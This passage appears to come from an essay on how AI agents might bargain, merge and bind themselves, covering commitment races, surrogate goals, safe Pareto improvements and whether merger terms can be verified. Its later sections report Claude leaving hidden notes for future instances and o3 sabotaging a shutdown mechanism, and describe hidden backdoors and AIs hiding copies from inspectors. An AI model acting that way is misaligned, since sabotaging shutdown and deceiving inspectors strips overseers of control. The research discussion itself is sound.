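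Restricting which commitments are available can reduce the number of possible outcomes, and Kalai and colleagues cite Nash's 1953 article as an example. In Nash's game, players commit to their threats first and make binding demands only after seeing each other's threats. They can't bind themselves to a demand from the start, or to a plan that depends on the other's commitments. The single division in Nash's theory therefore depends on these restrictions as well as on the ability to make commitments.

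### Recognising a partner

Comparing texts is a fragile way to recognise a partner, since a single extra space would cause a conflict. A better program would predict how the other will behave. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that no algorithm can do this for every possible program. They instead use language models to interpret the code and write a program in response.

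Programs can also simulate each other. To prevent an endless chain of simulations, each program can cooperate immediately with some small probability and otherwise run a simulation. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), such programs are easy to write and can deal with opponents that are hard to interpret. But earlier versions supported far fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's theorem allows, even with two players. Agents that needed a more robust way to recognise each other might therefore have fewer divisions to choose from.

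Private information further limits which divisions commitments can hold. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers players who make conditional commitments after learning something that the others don't know. Their payoffs must also be incentive compatible, which means that no player could gain by pretending to know something else. This requirement can rule out efficient agreements. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that some of these agreements become possible again if players can make conditional commitments to reveal what they know. For example, two agents might each agree to disclose how much they would lose in a war only if the other did the same.

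### Nobody left to object

The stability claim assumes that a dissatisfied party can reopen the terms. A and B still exist as separate agents after submitting their programs, but if they merge completely and hand all their resources to one successor, neither remains to demand a larger share or refuse the other's demand.

The successor could still rewrite its own goals, but it has no reason to. Suppose it gives A's utility a weight of 0.52 and B's a weight of 0.48, and both utilities are logarithmic, so it divides the 100 units 52-48. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 would lead it to divide them 60-40, but it judges that change by its current weights. By those weights, the current division is worth 0.52 ln 52 + 0.48 ln 48, or about 3.913, and the new one would be worth 0.52 ln 60 + 0.48 ln 40, or about 3.900. The successor therefore keeps its weights, even if A would have had a 90% chance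 of winning a war.

As explained earlier, these weights would give A everything if utilities were linear, so the parents would have to write the 52-48 division directly into the successor's goals. The successor would have no more reason to change it.

This argument requires the parents to hand over everything. Critch and Russell point out that the people or states that build a shared agent usually continue to exist alongside it, but leave for future work the case in which the builders keep some control. A parent that had hidden some weapons could still threaten the successor. The argument does not address whether real AI systems could prove that they had kept nothing back.

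### When the better forecaster gains weight

An efficient successor has to shift its priorities over time if its parents start from different beliefs. Critch (2017) derives the exact rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. After each observation, the successor multiplies each parent's original weight by the probability that parent had assigned to everything observed so far. The results determine how much each parent's goal counts from then on. The successor also uses each parent's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that parent's goal.

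Suppose A and B start with equal weights. A thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening, and B thinks it has a 10% chance.

| What the successor observes | A's weight times A's probability | B's weight times B's probability | New priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 90-10 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 10-90 |
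| The event and a second one like it both happen | 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | About 99-1 |

B agrees to this rule because it expects to benefit. Critch gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and zero from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour.

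If the robot always gives Alice's and Bob's utilities equal weight, it cuts the cake in half and they get 20 each, since 20 + 20 is more than 30. Both would prefer the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, because each is 90% sure of getting it and so expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can give them both 27.

With shifting weights, the robot does what Alice and Bob want, in effect settling a bet between them. When it sees a red cake, Alice's utility counts nine times as much as Bob's. The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake, which scores 0.9 × 30 = 27. Cutting it in half would score 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it all to Bob would score 0.1 × 30 = 3.

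The successor will end up mostly pursuing the goal of whichever parent makes better predictions, even if that parent would have lost a war, so the shift doesn't depend on power. It doesn't involve renegotiation either. Critch proves that every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the utilities the parents expect at the start, with weights that never change.

But the rule makes enforcement more important. Bob was happy to bet on the colour of the cake, but once the robot sees a red one, he would prefer to call off the bet. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. If the successor divides 100 units in proportion to its priorities and B could still leave with 30, B would leave rather than accept 10. Parents that can leave therefore have to make smaller bets and miss some of the benefits of merging.

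Wei Dai has questioned whether Critch's result is a problem for AIs that merge. If merging is common, AIs are likely to use decision-making methods that still work after a merger, just as an AI that can modify itself is likely to use methods that it won't want to replace. Dai tentatively suggests that updateless decision theory may already be such a method. Like Critch's article, Dai's suggestion sets aside uncertainty about the results of long calculations.

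An updateless agent chooses the plan that looks best from its original point of view and carries it out without re-evaluating it after learning more. An updateless successor could judge each plan for the cake using Alice's and Bob's original beliefs. With equal weights, the plan that settles the bet is worth 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 27 = 27, while cutting the cake in half is worth 20, so the successor would choose the bet without changing its weights. This changes how we describe the successor more than what it does, since Alice still gets the whole cake if it is red.

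The result also requires the parents to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If two superintelligent agents shared their evidence before merging and came to assign the same probability to every observation, the successor's priorities would never shift.

### Power before the signature

The main reply to these arguments is that an agreement binds the parties only after they sign it. Until then, either can refuse, threaten or fight, so power can still shape the terms. Critch admits that his theorem doesn't settle this. A successor that served only one parent would be efficient, but the other parent would never agree to build it. The successor has to offer each parent more than it could get without a deal, and each has a reason to exaggerate what it could get without one.

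Nash's threat game shows how much power can matter at this stage, since sabotage in that model leads to a 55-45 division even though the final agreement is binding. Binding agreements could also make power more important during the talks, because a party that accepts poor terms can't improve them later. An agent that expected to grow stronger might delay signing, and both agents might build weapons before the talks began. They might also try to commit themselves to demands in advance, and those demands might be incompatible.

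Someone who believes that merger terms must follow power can instead claim that agents will sign only terms that match their power. This prediction needs a theory of bargaining to support it, because the terms agents agree to depend on the role war plays in the negotiation. If A has a 60% chance of winning a war, it gets 58 units when war is the disagreement point and 50 when war is only an outside option.

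The two claims also predict different outcomes when power changes after the agreement. Suppose A and B merge while each has an even chance of winning a war. Both theories of bargaining then predict a 50-50 division. If A would later have had a 90% chance of winning, the stability claim predicts that the parties will reopen the terms, but if the merger is binding, the division stays 50-50.

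## The case for refusing threats or making them harmless

Threats can shape even a binding agreement if the agents make them before they sign. But an agent gains nothing by threatening another agent that won't respond. Some writers argue that rational agents would refuse to make concessions to get threats withdrawn, so the ability to do harm shouldn't count as bargaining power. Others expect threats to continue and look for ways to make them less destructive when bargaining fails.

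### Binding yourself as a source of strength

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, traced bargaining power to "the power to bind oneself" and doubted that bargaining favours whoever is richer, cleverer or better armed. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for it. Paying $16,001 would now cost the buyer over $21,000, so the buyer won't do it. The seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

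The seller could try to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. A commitment is therefore weaker the more easily the other side can undo it.

In the war over 100 units, B has a 40% chance of winning and would get 42 under Nash's solution. If B first binds itself to refuse anything below 51, A can get 49 by agreeing or 48 by fighting, so A agrees. If A commits first, it can get 67 in the same way. The odds and costs of war are the same in both cases and limit what each agent can demand, but within those limits the outcome depends on who can make a commitment and show it to the other first.

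A commitment can also protect an agent from threats. In the sabotage example, B threatens sabotage because it expects A to make concessions. If A has already bound itself to keep building and concede nothing, sabotage would only cut B's payoff from 40 to 30, so B has no reason to threaten it. Schelling stresses that the target has to show that it won't give in before the other side commits to the threat, because refusing after that only ensures that both sides suffer.

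Schelling also describes institutions that protect people by making them unable to comply with a threat or to prove that they complied. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion because they can't prove how they voted. A negotiator with authority to discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars can't make concessions in response to a threat about some other tariff.

### Which demands count as extortion

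As the doomsday buttons showed, Nash's threat solution gives agents a reason to find new ways of doing harm. The online essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* makes this objection to the coco value, Kalai and Kalai's version of that solution. An agent that never made concessions to avoid harm would remove this incentive.

Such an agent would need a way to recognise extortion. One possible test is whether the other side would still carry out its threat if it knew that doing so wouldn't change the target's behaviour. By this test, leaving for a better offer isn't extortion, and neither is B going to war when A offers it less than 32 units. Sabotage is extortion, because both agents would rather build.

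The essay suggests a disagreement point based on similar reasoning, in which each agent's fallback is its best response to the other's. The agents would then split any remaining gain equally. In the sabotage example, both agents would build if the talks failed, so the terms would be 60-40 instead of Nash's 55-45.

Many games have several such fallbacks. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would most like the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. If either driver plans to go straight, the other's best response is to swerve. Each driver can therefore describe its own refusal to swerve as a reasonable plan and the other's as a threat.

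Ordinary haggling also counts as a threat under this test. Suppose A offers B 33 of the 100 units. B would get only 32 from war, so refusing would leave B 1 unit worse off, and B would refuse only in the hope of a better offer. By the test, B is making a threat, and A should ignore it. If B makes the offers, the same reasoning leaves A with 49. An agent that wants to resist extortion without accepting every poor offer needs some view of what each side is entitled to, which is what the two are bargaining about.

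Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested accepting unfair offers just rarely enough that the other side doesn't gain by making them. Suppose B considers a 58-42 split fair and A demands 63. If B accepts with a probability just below two-thirds and they otherwise fight, which is worth 48 to A, then A can expect slightly less than 48 + (15 × 2/3) = 58, so it gains nothing from the higher demand. B expects about 35. Two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness would still usually reach a deal, but in this example they would go to war about a third of the time.

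A reply to the essay argues that carrying out a threat is not irrational. Agents that can choose their policies in advance may do better by choosing to carry out threats, as Nash assumed. The reply suggests basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when talks fail, but admits that this is hard to establish because nobody observes the conflicts that agents avoid.

### The ROSE value

The essay's author, Alex Appel, later proposed a more precise way to reduce the influence of threats. The ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction") applies to agents who can pay each other. With two agents, it works as follows:

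1. One agent commits to an action. The other then does whatever is best for itself, unless the first pays it to do something else.
2. The first agent can therefore collect the largest total that the two can produce after its action, minus the most that the other could get on its own. It chooses the action that makes this amount as large as possible.
3. The second agent offers to guarantee the first that amount if they both choose the actions with the largest total of all, and keeps the rest.
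4. The calculation is repeated with the other agent going first, and each agent's ROSE value is the average of its two payoffs.

The table applies this to the sabotage example.

| First agent's action | Largest total | Most the other could get | What the first agent can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A builds | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| A sabotages | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| B builds | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B sabotages | 50 | 20 | 30 |

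Each agent does better by building when it goes first, so A gets 60 and B gets 40 in either order. Sabotage doesn't help B because it reduces the total by 50 and A's best payoff by only 40.

Suppose B gets a button that would destroy 30 of A's units whatever A did, at no cost to B. Under Nash's solution, this moves 15 more units from A to B, and the settlement becomes 40-60. Under the ROSE value, pressing the button would lower the total and A's best payoff by the same 30 units, so the settlement stays at 60-40.

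The protection is weaker against conditional threats, where the target can avoid the harm by giving in. Suppose A can also surrender by abandoning its own project to work on B's, which gives A 10 units and B 80, whatever B does. If B goes first and sabotages, A could still get 20 by building. B can instead get A to surrender by giving it 10 units, which leaves A with 20 and B with 70. A would then get 30 when B goes first and 60 when A does, so the ROSE value falls to 45 for A and rises to 55 for B. Nash's solution is still 55-45, because A would never choose surrender as a threat. A would be better off here if it were unable to surrender, as Schelling might have expected.

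Appel acknowledges that the ROSE value rewards conditional threats. The reward depends on what the other side would give up to avoid the punishment, but making the punishment more destructive doesn't necessarily increase the reward.

The ROSE value doesn't remove the influence of power either. In the war over 100 units, A can demand 68 if it goes first, since B would get 32 from war. If B goes first, A gets 48. The average is 58, the same as in Nash's solution. Sabotage hurts the agent that carries it out, but each agent would choose war if the other offered it too little. So an agent could refuse to reward pure destruction and still accept terms that depend on who would win a war.

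With three or more agents, the ROSE value averages over every possible order. If the agents can't pay each other, there may be several ROSE solutions, and the agents would have to bargain over which one to use. For a simple case where one agent can only pay the other, Appel proved that the ROSE solution is the only one that meets a short list of conditions. Appel was less satisfied with the conditions needed for two agents who can both act.

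### How the rule affects spending on weapons

A bargaining rule that makes the terms depend heavily on threats can be bad for both sides. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two agents who dispute a piece of land. Each also has its own land and a fixed amount of labour, which it can use to produce goods or make guns. Extra guns improve its chance of winning a war but leave less labour for production. The agents can't make an enforceable agreement to limit arms. After arming, they divide the disputed land by a rule they both expected, without going to war.

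The model compares three rules. The first gives both agents the same gain over what they would expect from war. Under the equal sacrifice rule, each agent gives up the same amount compared with its ideal outcome, in which the other gets only its war payoff. The third, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, falls between the other two.

To see why the rule matters, suppose each agent's utility is the square root of its resources and a war over 100 units would destroy 20 of them. The table shows what A gains by raising its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, before subtracting the cost of the weapons.

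| Rule | A's share at 50% | A's share at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 50 | 62.5 |
| Nash | 50 | 59.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50 | 59.0 |
| Equal sacrifice | 50 | 56.4 |

An agent has the most reason to arm under equal gains and the least under equal sacrifice. Identical agents arm equally and each get half the land under any rule, so their guns only reduce production. Anbarci and colleagues prove that such agents buy the most guns and end up worst off under equal gains, and buy the fewest and end up best off under equal sacrifice. They found Nash's solution too hard to compare mathematically, but in simulations it resembled Kalai–Smorodinsky. When the agents are very different, there may be no rule that both prefer.

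A later model, in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds trade between the two sides. If the gains from trade are large, the equal-gains or equal-sacrifice rule can support peace with no weapons, whereas Nash bargaining always leads to some arming.

Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomatic norms against making threats may therefore do some good, even when everyone arms. The same reasoning gives two AIs a motive to agree early on a rule that is less sensitive to power. However, all three rules still give each agent at least its war payoff. If the agents value resources linearly, the three rules and the other major bargaining solutions all give the same result, so choosing between them wouldn't discourage the agents from arming.

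### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, both sides may commit too soon. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls agents that care only about the consequences of their actions both bullies and cowards. They threaten whenever they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to.

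In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Both may lock in before discovering that their demands are incompatible. Schelling described the same problem earlier, with bargainers who send each other binding letters that cross in the post.

Suppose A and B are equally strong and a war over 100 units would destroy 40, so each expects 30 from fighting. If neither commits to a demand, they split the units equally. If only one commits to demanding 60, the other accepts 40. The table shows what an agent gets.

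| | The other hasn't committed | The other has committed |
|---|---|---|
| It commits to demanding 60 | 60 | 30 |
| It doesn't commit | 50 | 40 |

An agent gains 10 units by committing if the other hasn't committed and loses 10 if the other has, so committing is worthwhile whenever the other is less than 50% likely to have committed already. If each commits half the time, neither has a reason to change, and they go to war one time in four. Each expects 45 units, although both know they could have had 50.

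An AI could instead promise to drop its demand if it proved incompatible with the other AI's. But according to the agenda, the other AI might then demand more, knowing that the first would back down. Each might therefore prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

Commitment races are a serious objection to refusing threats, because a refusal is also a commitment. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs separately resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet many years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

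Kokotajlo argues that superintelligent agents might not wait to commit, even if they foresee this. They would benefit collectively from learning more first, but each could gain individually by committing earlier. An AI might therefore make its most important commitments while still relatively ignorant. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, but argues that the stakes justify much more thought.

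### Keeping the demands and reducing the damage

Agents that can't agree on fair terms may still be able to agree on a way to make their disagreement less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) defines this formally for two players who act through programs. For every pair of programs they might have used, the change must give both players at least as high a payoff as the original pair would have, and for some pair it must give at least one player a higher payoff.

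Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who let representatives bargain for them. The people may not know how their representatives will play, but they can give the representatives a different game, in which each outcome is at least as good for everyone as the corresponding outcome of the original. If the representatives play the new game as they would have played the old one, nobody is worse off.

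Suppose A and B can replace war with a limited contest that destroys only 20 units, leaving each with 40. If each still commits to demanding 60 half the time, each can expect 47.5 units instead of 45. But the smaller losses may change how they bargain. Committing now gets an agent 60 instead of 50 if the other doesn't commit, and either choice gets it 40 if the other does. Both therefore commit, the contest always takes place, and each ends up with 40, less than the 45 it could expect before. The change helps only if the agents bargain as if a clash would still destroy as much as war.

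Safe Pareto improvements reduce what the agents lose when their demands turn out to be incompatible, but they avoid the question of what is fair. A stronger agent can still demand more than a weaker one, so these improvements give no reason to expect terms that depend less on power.

### Surrogate goals

An agent can make a threat less harmful by giving the other side something else to threaten. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob lets an AI agent make his decisions and instructs it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and she is just as likely to get what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

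The agent's goal of preventing Alice from burning money is what Tobias Baumann called a surrogate goal in 2017. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out two advantages over refusing all threats. A surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off, so she has no reason to resist it, and Bob doesn't have to decide whether her demand is legitimate. But Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. She would also be indifferent between threatening to burn money and making the original threat, so Bob might need to make the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original one.

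Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its business directory. In the first version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours, which would cost the company money. In the second, it threatens to burn the same amount. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat that the model should ignore.

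The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old by the time the article appeared. In early tests, some never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write more elaborate instructions before they could make a useful comparison. They then sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared four methods:

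- The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones. The researchers used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation. The model made its decision without seeing any mention of surrogate goals.
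- The last method was the same, except that the researchers fine-tuned the model that did the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses most closely, followed closely by the three-step method. The simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method produced usable results in only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

The researchers also tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to make sure the models didn't start protecting money from fire in general.

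| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Simple prompt without written reasoning | More than 10% |

The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more questions. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

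The experiments show that fairly simple methods can make a model respond similarly to two kinds of threat when its only choices are to give in or refuse. They didn't test whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. Matching the threats would be harder if the target could respond in other ways, such as running its own advertisements, or if the original threat affected a third party.

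### Programs that renegotiate after a failure

DiGiovanni and colleagues take a different approach, which they call renegotiation. They use the term for escaping a failed attempt to reach an agreement, although in bargaining theory it usually means reopening an existing one. In the program games described earlier, a renegotiation program makes the same demand as the agent's original program. If the demands are incompatible and the other program can also renegotiate, both propose outcomes better for everyone than the conflict, and they carry one out if their proposals match.

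The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two agents bargaining over the values of a shared successor. A demands 50% and B demands 80%, so they fail to agree. Under their original programs, B would then trigger a doomsday device. Under the renegotiation programs, both agents try to take over, but neither uses the device. Neither changes its demand, and each still acts as it originally would have against a program that can't renegotiate.

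This makes renegotiation safe, but an agent might still hold out for an improvement that favoured it more. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which each agent would individually prefer to use the same kind of renegotiation. They guarantee that a conflict leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In the example, A would have got 20% by conceding and B 50%, so together they lose at most 30% of the total. A can safely allow B up to 50% after a conflict, because B could have had that much by accepting A's demand and so gains nothing by causing the conflict.

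Macé (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, summarises the central result as showing that sufficiently transparent agents have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the result also depends on assumptions about the agents' beliefs and about whether they can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances. Giving both agents the right incentives may also be harder if one commits first.

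Another open question is how to stop agents from raising their demands because they expect disagreement to do less damage. In the limited contest example, higher demands left both agents with 40 units instead of 45. An agent might therefore agree to take part only if the other's demand met certain conditions, and the agenda considers two. The weaker condition is that the other would make the same demand whether or not the agent took part. DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs satisfy this, since they don't adjust their demands to the opponent's willingness to renegotiate. The stricter condition is that the other's demand also doesn't depend on what it expected the agent to do. If B chose a program that always demands 80% because it expected A to renegotiate, B's demand would meet the first condition but not the second.

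Under the stricter condition, the order of commitments would matter. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal first chooses its demands while caring about the surrogate threats it may face. If it fixes its demands first, it can set them high, knowing that a surrogate goal will later protect it from the consequences. According to the agenda, surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before any other bargaining commitments.

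The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule out these improvements by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all the humans, no one could approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone.

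## Whether AI agents can bind themselves and give up exit

A surrogate goal protects an agent only if the other side believes the agent has adopted it. Mergers raise the same problem on a larger scale. The theories of bargaining and war described so far differ in whether they assume a party can still leave, hide resources or take back control after the deal. Powell's states can always go back to war, but two parent agents that have handed everything to a successor can't. Which assumption fits superintelligent agents depends on what they can prove to each other.

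### What the parents would have to prove

A merger that neither parent can undo has to meet four conditions:

- Both parents can read the successor's goals well enough to see that they match the agreed terms.
- The agent that takes control is the one they inspected, with no back door and no later changes.
- Each parent hands over everything it owns, including weapons and computers that the other may not know about.
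- Neither parent leaves behind a copy of itself or another agent that would act for it.

The parents can study the successor's goals and code for as long as they like. It is harder to prove that no weapon or copy remains elsewhere, because even a perfect inspection of the successor can't rule out a computer buried on a distant moon.

The parents may not need to inspect each other's minds as closely. A could misstate its goals during the talks to get better terms, but after the handover its private intentions matter only if it has kept something back.

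The handover need not leave either parent exposed. Suppose that in the war over 100 units, each agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total military force, 60% for A and 40% for B, and that the successor fights whichever parent breaks the agreement. If A first transfers 3% of the total force, its chance of winning falls to 57%, while B's stays at 40% because B would now face A and the successor together. Each later transfer also weakens the parent that makes it without improving the other's chance. The danger is that the successor secretly serves one parent, so that every transfer makes that parent stronger.

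### A successor built for inspection

Investigators could copy a digital negotiator, run it thousands of times and watch its internal computations, which they can't do with a human. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how testers could put copies of an AI in simulated crises and look for signs that it was trying to work out whether the crisis was real. With good enough tools, they might change its beliefs to see what it would do if it were sure nobody was testing it. In a merger, each parent could run its own tests on the same successor.

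The parents could also choose a design that is easy to inspect, instead of trying to interpret their own networks. Forethought suggests, speculatively, that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the military power to enforce it. This would solve the commitment problem that leads to war in Fearon's and Powell's models, if every group could check the design.

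An existing agent might also make its goals easier for others to read. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a paperclip maximiser that changes its goals so that it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips and would regard a return to its old goals as a bad outcome. It realises that its programmers probably think it is pretending, so it rewrites its code to make its goals easier for humans to understand. Miller and colleagues also suggest that artificial general intelligences in very competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, because that function influences other agents favourably. Such agents might have much less to bargain over.

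### Opaque networks and hidden copies

Today's AI systems are a poor basis for this kind of trust. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that machine learning routinely produces agents whose goals are opaque, and cites work that questions whether language models have stable preferences at all. Such an agent might be unable to state its own goals precisely, let alone prove them to a rival.

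Exchanging the networks themselves wouldn't necessarily help. Lin and colleagues had agents exchange readable source code instead because, they note, a network's parameters are an unstructured representation of its behaviour, and different parameters can represent the same behaviour.

No algorithm can predict the behaviour of every possible program, so the parents might need a formal proof written specifically for their successor. According to *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016), such proofs are extremely laborious to write by hand, and every revision of the software would need a new one. This doesn't rule out a verified merger, since the parents can choose a design that makes the proof possible, and superintelligent agents could probably write proofs much faster than people can. But a successor that kept improving itself would need a new proof for each version,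 and its parents would no longer be there to check it.

Tests can also miss a hidden back door. Forethought gives the example of one triggered by an input that is hard to produce but easy to recognise, such as the prime factors of a very large number. If A helped to write the successor and was the only one that knew the factors, it could hide a back door that opened only when someone supplied them. B could run a billion tests without triggering it. Forethought suggests supervising an AI closely whenever such an input appears, or examining its internal computations. B would have to insist on one of these before signing.

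Hiding is also easier for software than for people. An AI can copy itself to any suitable computer and show an inspector a different program from the one it normally runs. Hadfield and Koh mention safety tests in which Anthropic's model Claude, expecting its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. In another test, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Neither system was superintelligent, but a parent AI that had to shut itself down to complete a merger would have similar opportunities and a much larger incentive.

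### Keeping the terms for millions of years

A successor AI has to keep to the agreed terms even if the agents that built it are gone. Forethought argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Forethought does not claim that people or AIs are likely to do this.

Storing the terms is the easy part. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of getting a given bit wrong, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, or about 0.001% with five copies. Keeping copies in many places also protects against local disasters.

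Applying the terms is harder because an AI has to keep learning to pursue its goals, and what it learns might alter those goals or the concepts that define them. Forethought proposes frequently resetting AIs to a state that others have thoroughly tested, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. The institution could also store its original values as one or more minds and run a fresh copy to judge difficult cases. If it judged the risk of drift serious enough, it could halt philosophical or even technological progress.

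For a merger, this might mean keeping a copy of each parent to explain what that parent meant by the terms. These copies could complain about the successor's decisions, but they couldn't leave, because they would own nothing and run only when the successor started them.

Forethought's conclusion applies only to an institution that begins with uncontested military and economic dominance and can produce as many reliably loyal AIs as it needs. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption are solid, but they are less certain about aligning AIs and preventing their values from drifting. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

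That exception matters here because the story of paperclips and thumbtacks begins with such an encounter. Neither AI has uncontested dominance before the merger, and a third civilisation might challenge the successor later. Forethought also focuses on AIs of roughly human ability, with testers that are usually at least as capable as the systems they test. Two superintelligent parents could test a successor as capable as themselves, but they might not understand one much more capable than either.

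### Agents that read each other's strategies

Researchers have begun to test simpler versions of these abilities in language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after they removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Although this accuracy is impressive for a game, a 12% error rate would be alarming in an irreversible merger.

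In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code. Each of the ten runs had ten rounds, and the agents could revise their programs between rounds after seeing the opponent's previous version. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents wrote misleading programs but didn't score much better than their opponents. Programs read each other's code most in the first round, and later programs relied more on what had already happened.

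Earlier attempts to have ordinary programs respond to each other's code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code. The top three finishers did not use the code and played at random. Glass instead had players publish their strategies in ordinary language. In each round, one player could split a sum equally or keep all of it. A language model read both players' strategies and made the choice by applying that player's strategy.

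In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared only with players that would share with it. The strategy that always kept everything came last, because only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it. Although the player making the choice had complete power in that round, being known to share conditionally was an advantage. But a player in this game can't publish one strategy and follow another, because the language model applies the published text directly. Real agents would have to prove that the strategy they showed was the one they used.

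Partial information about another agent can still be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, players could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium when their programs had more information about each other.

### Agents that negotiate contracts

An agent can understand an agreement and still break it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language-model agents violated contracts when convenient, and concludes that reliable compliance will require real institutional incentives.

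*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of encouraging cooperation among six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The average payoffs below are on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated game with the same players | 59% | 99% |
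| Mediator that can act for the players | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

The last column comes from a simulated population in which higher-scoring models gradually became more common. The game enforces the contracts and the mediator's decisions, but cooperation in the repeated game has to be self-enforcing. That cooperation was less reliable than contracts or mediation at first, but nearly as good after selection. However, the games never changed, so no player gained new power that might tempt it to reopen an agreement.

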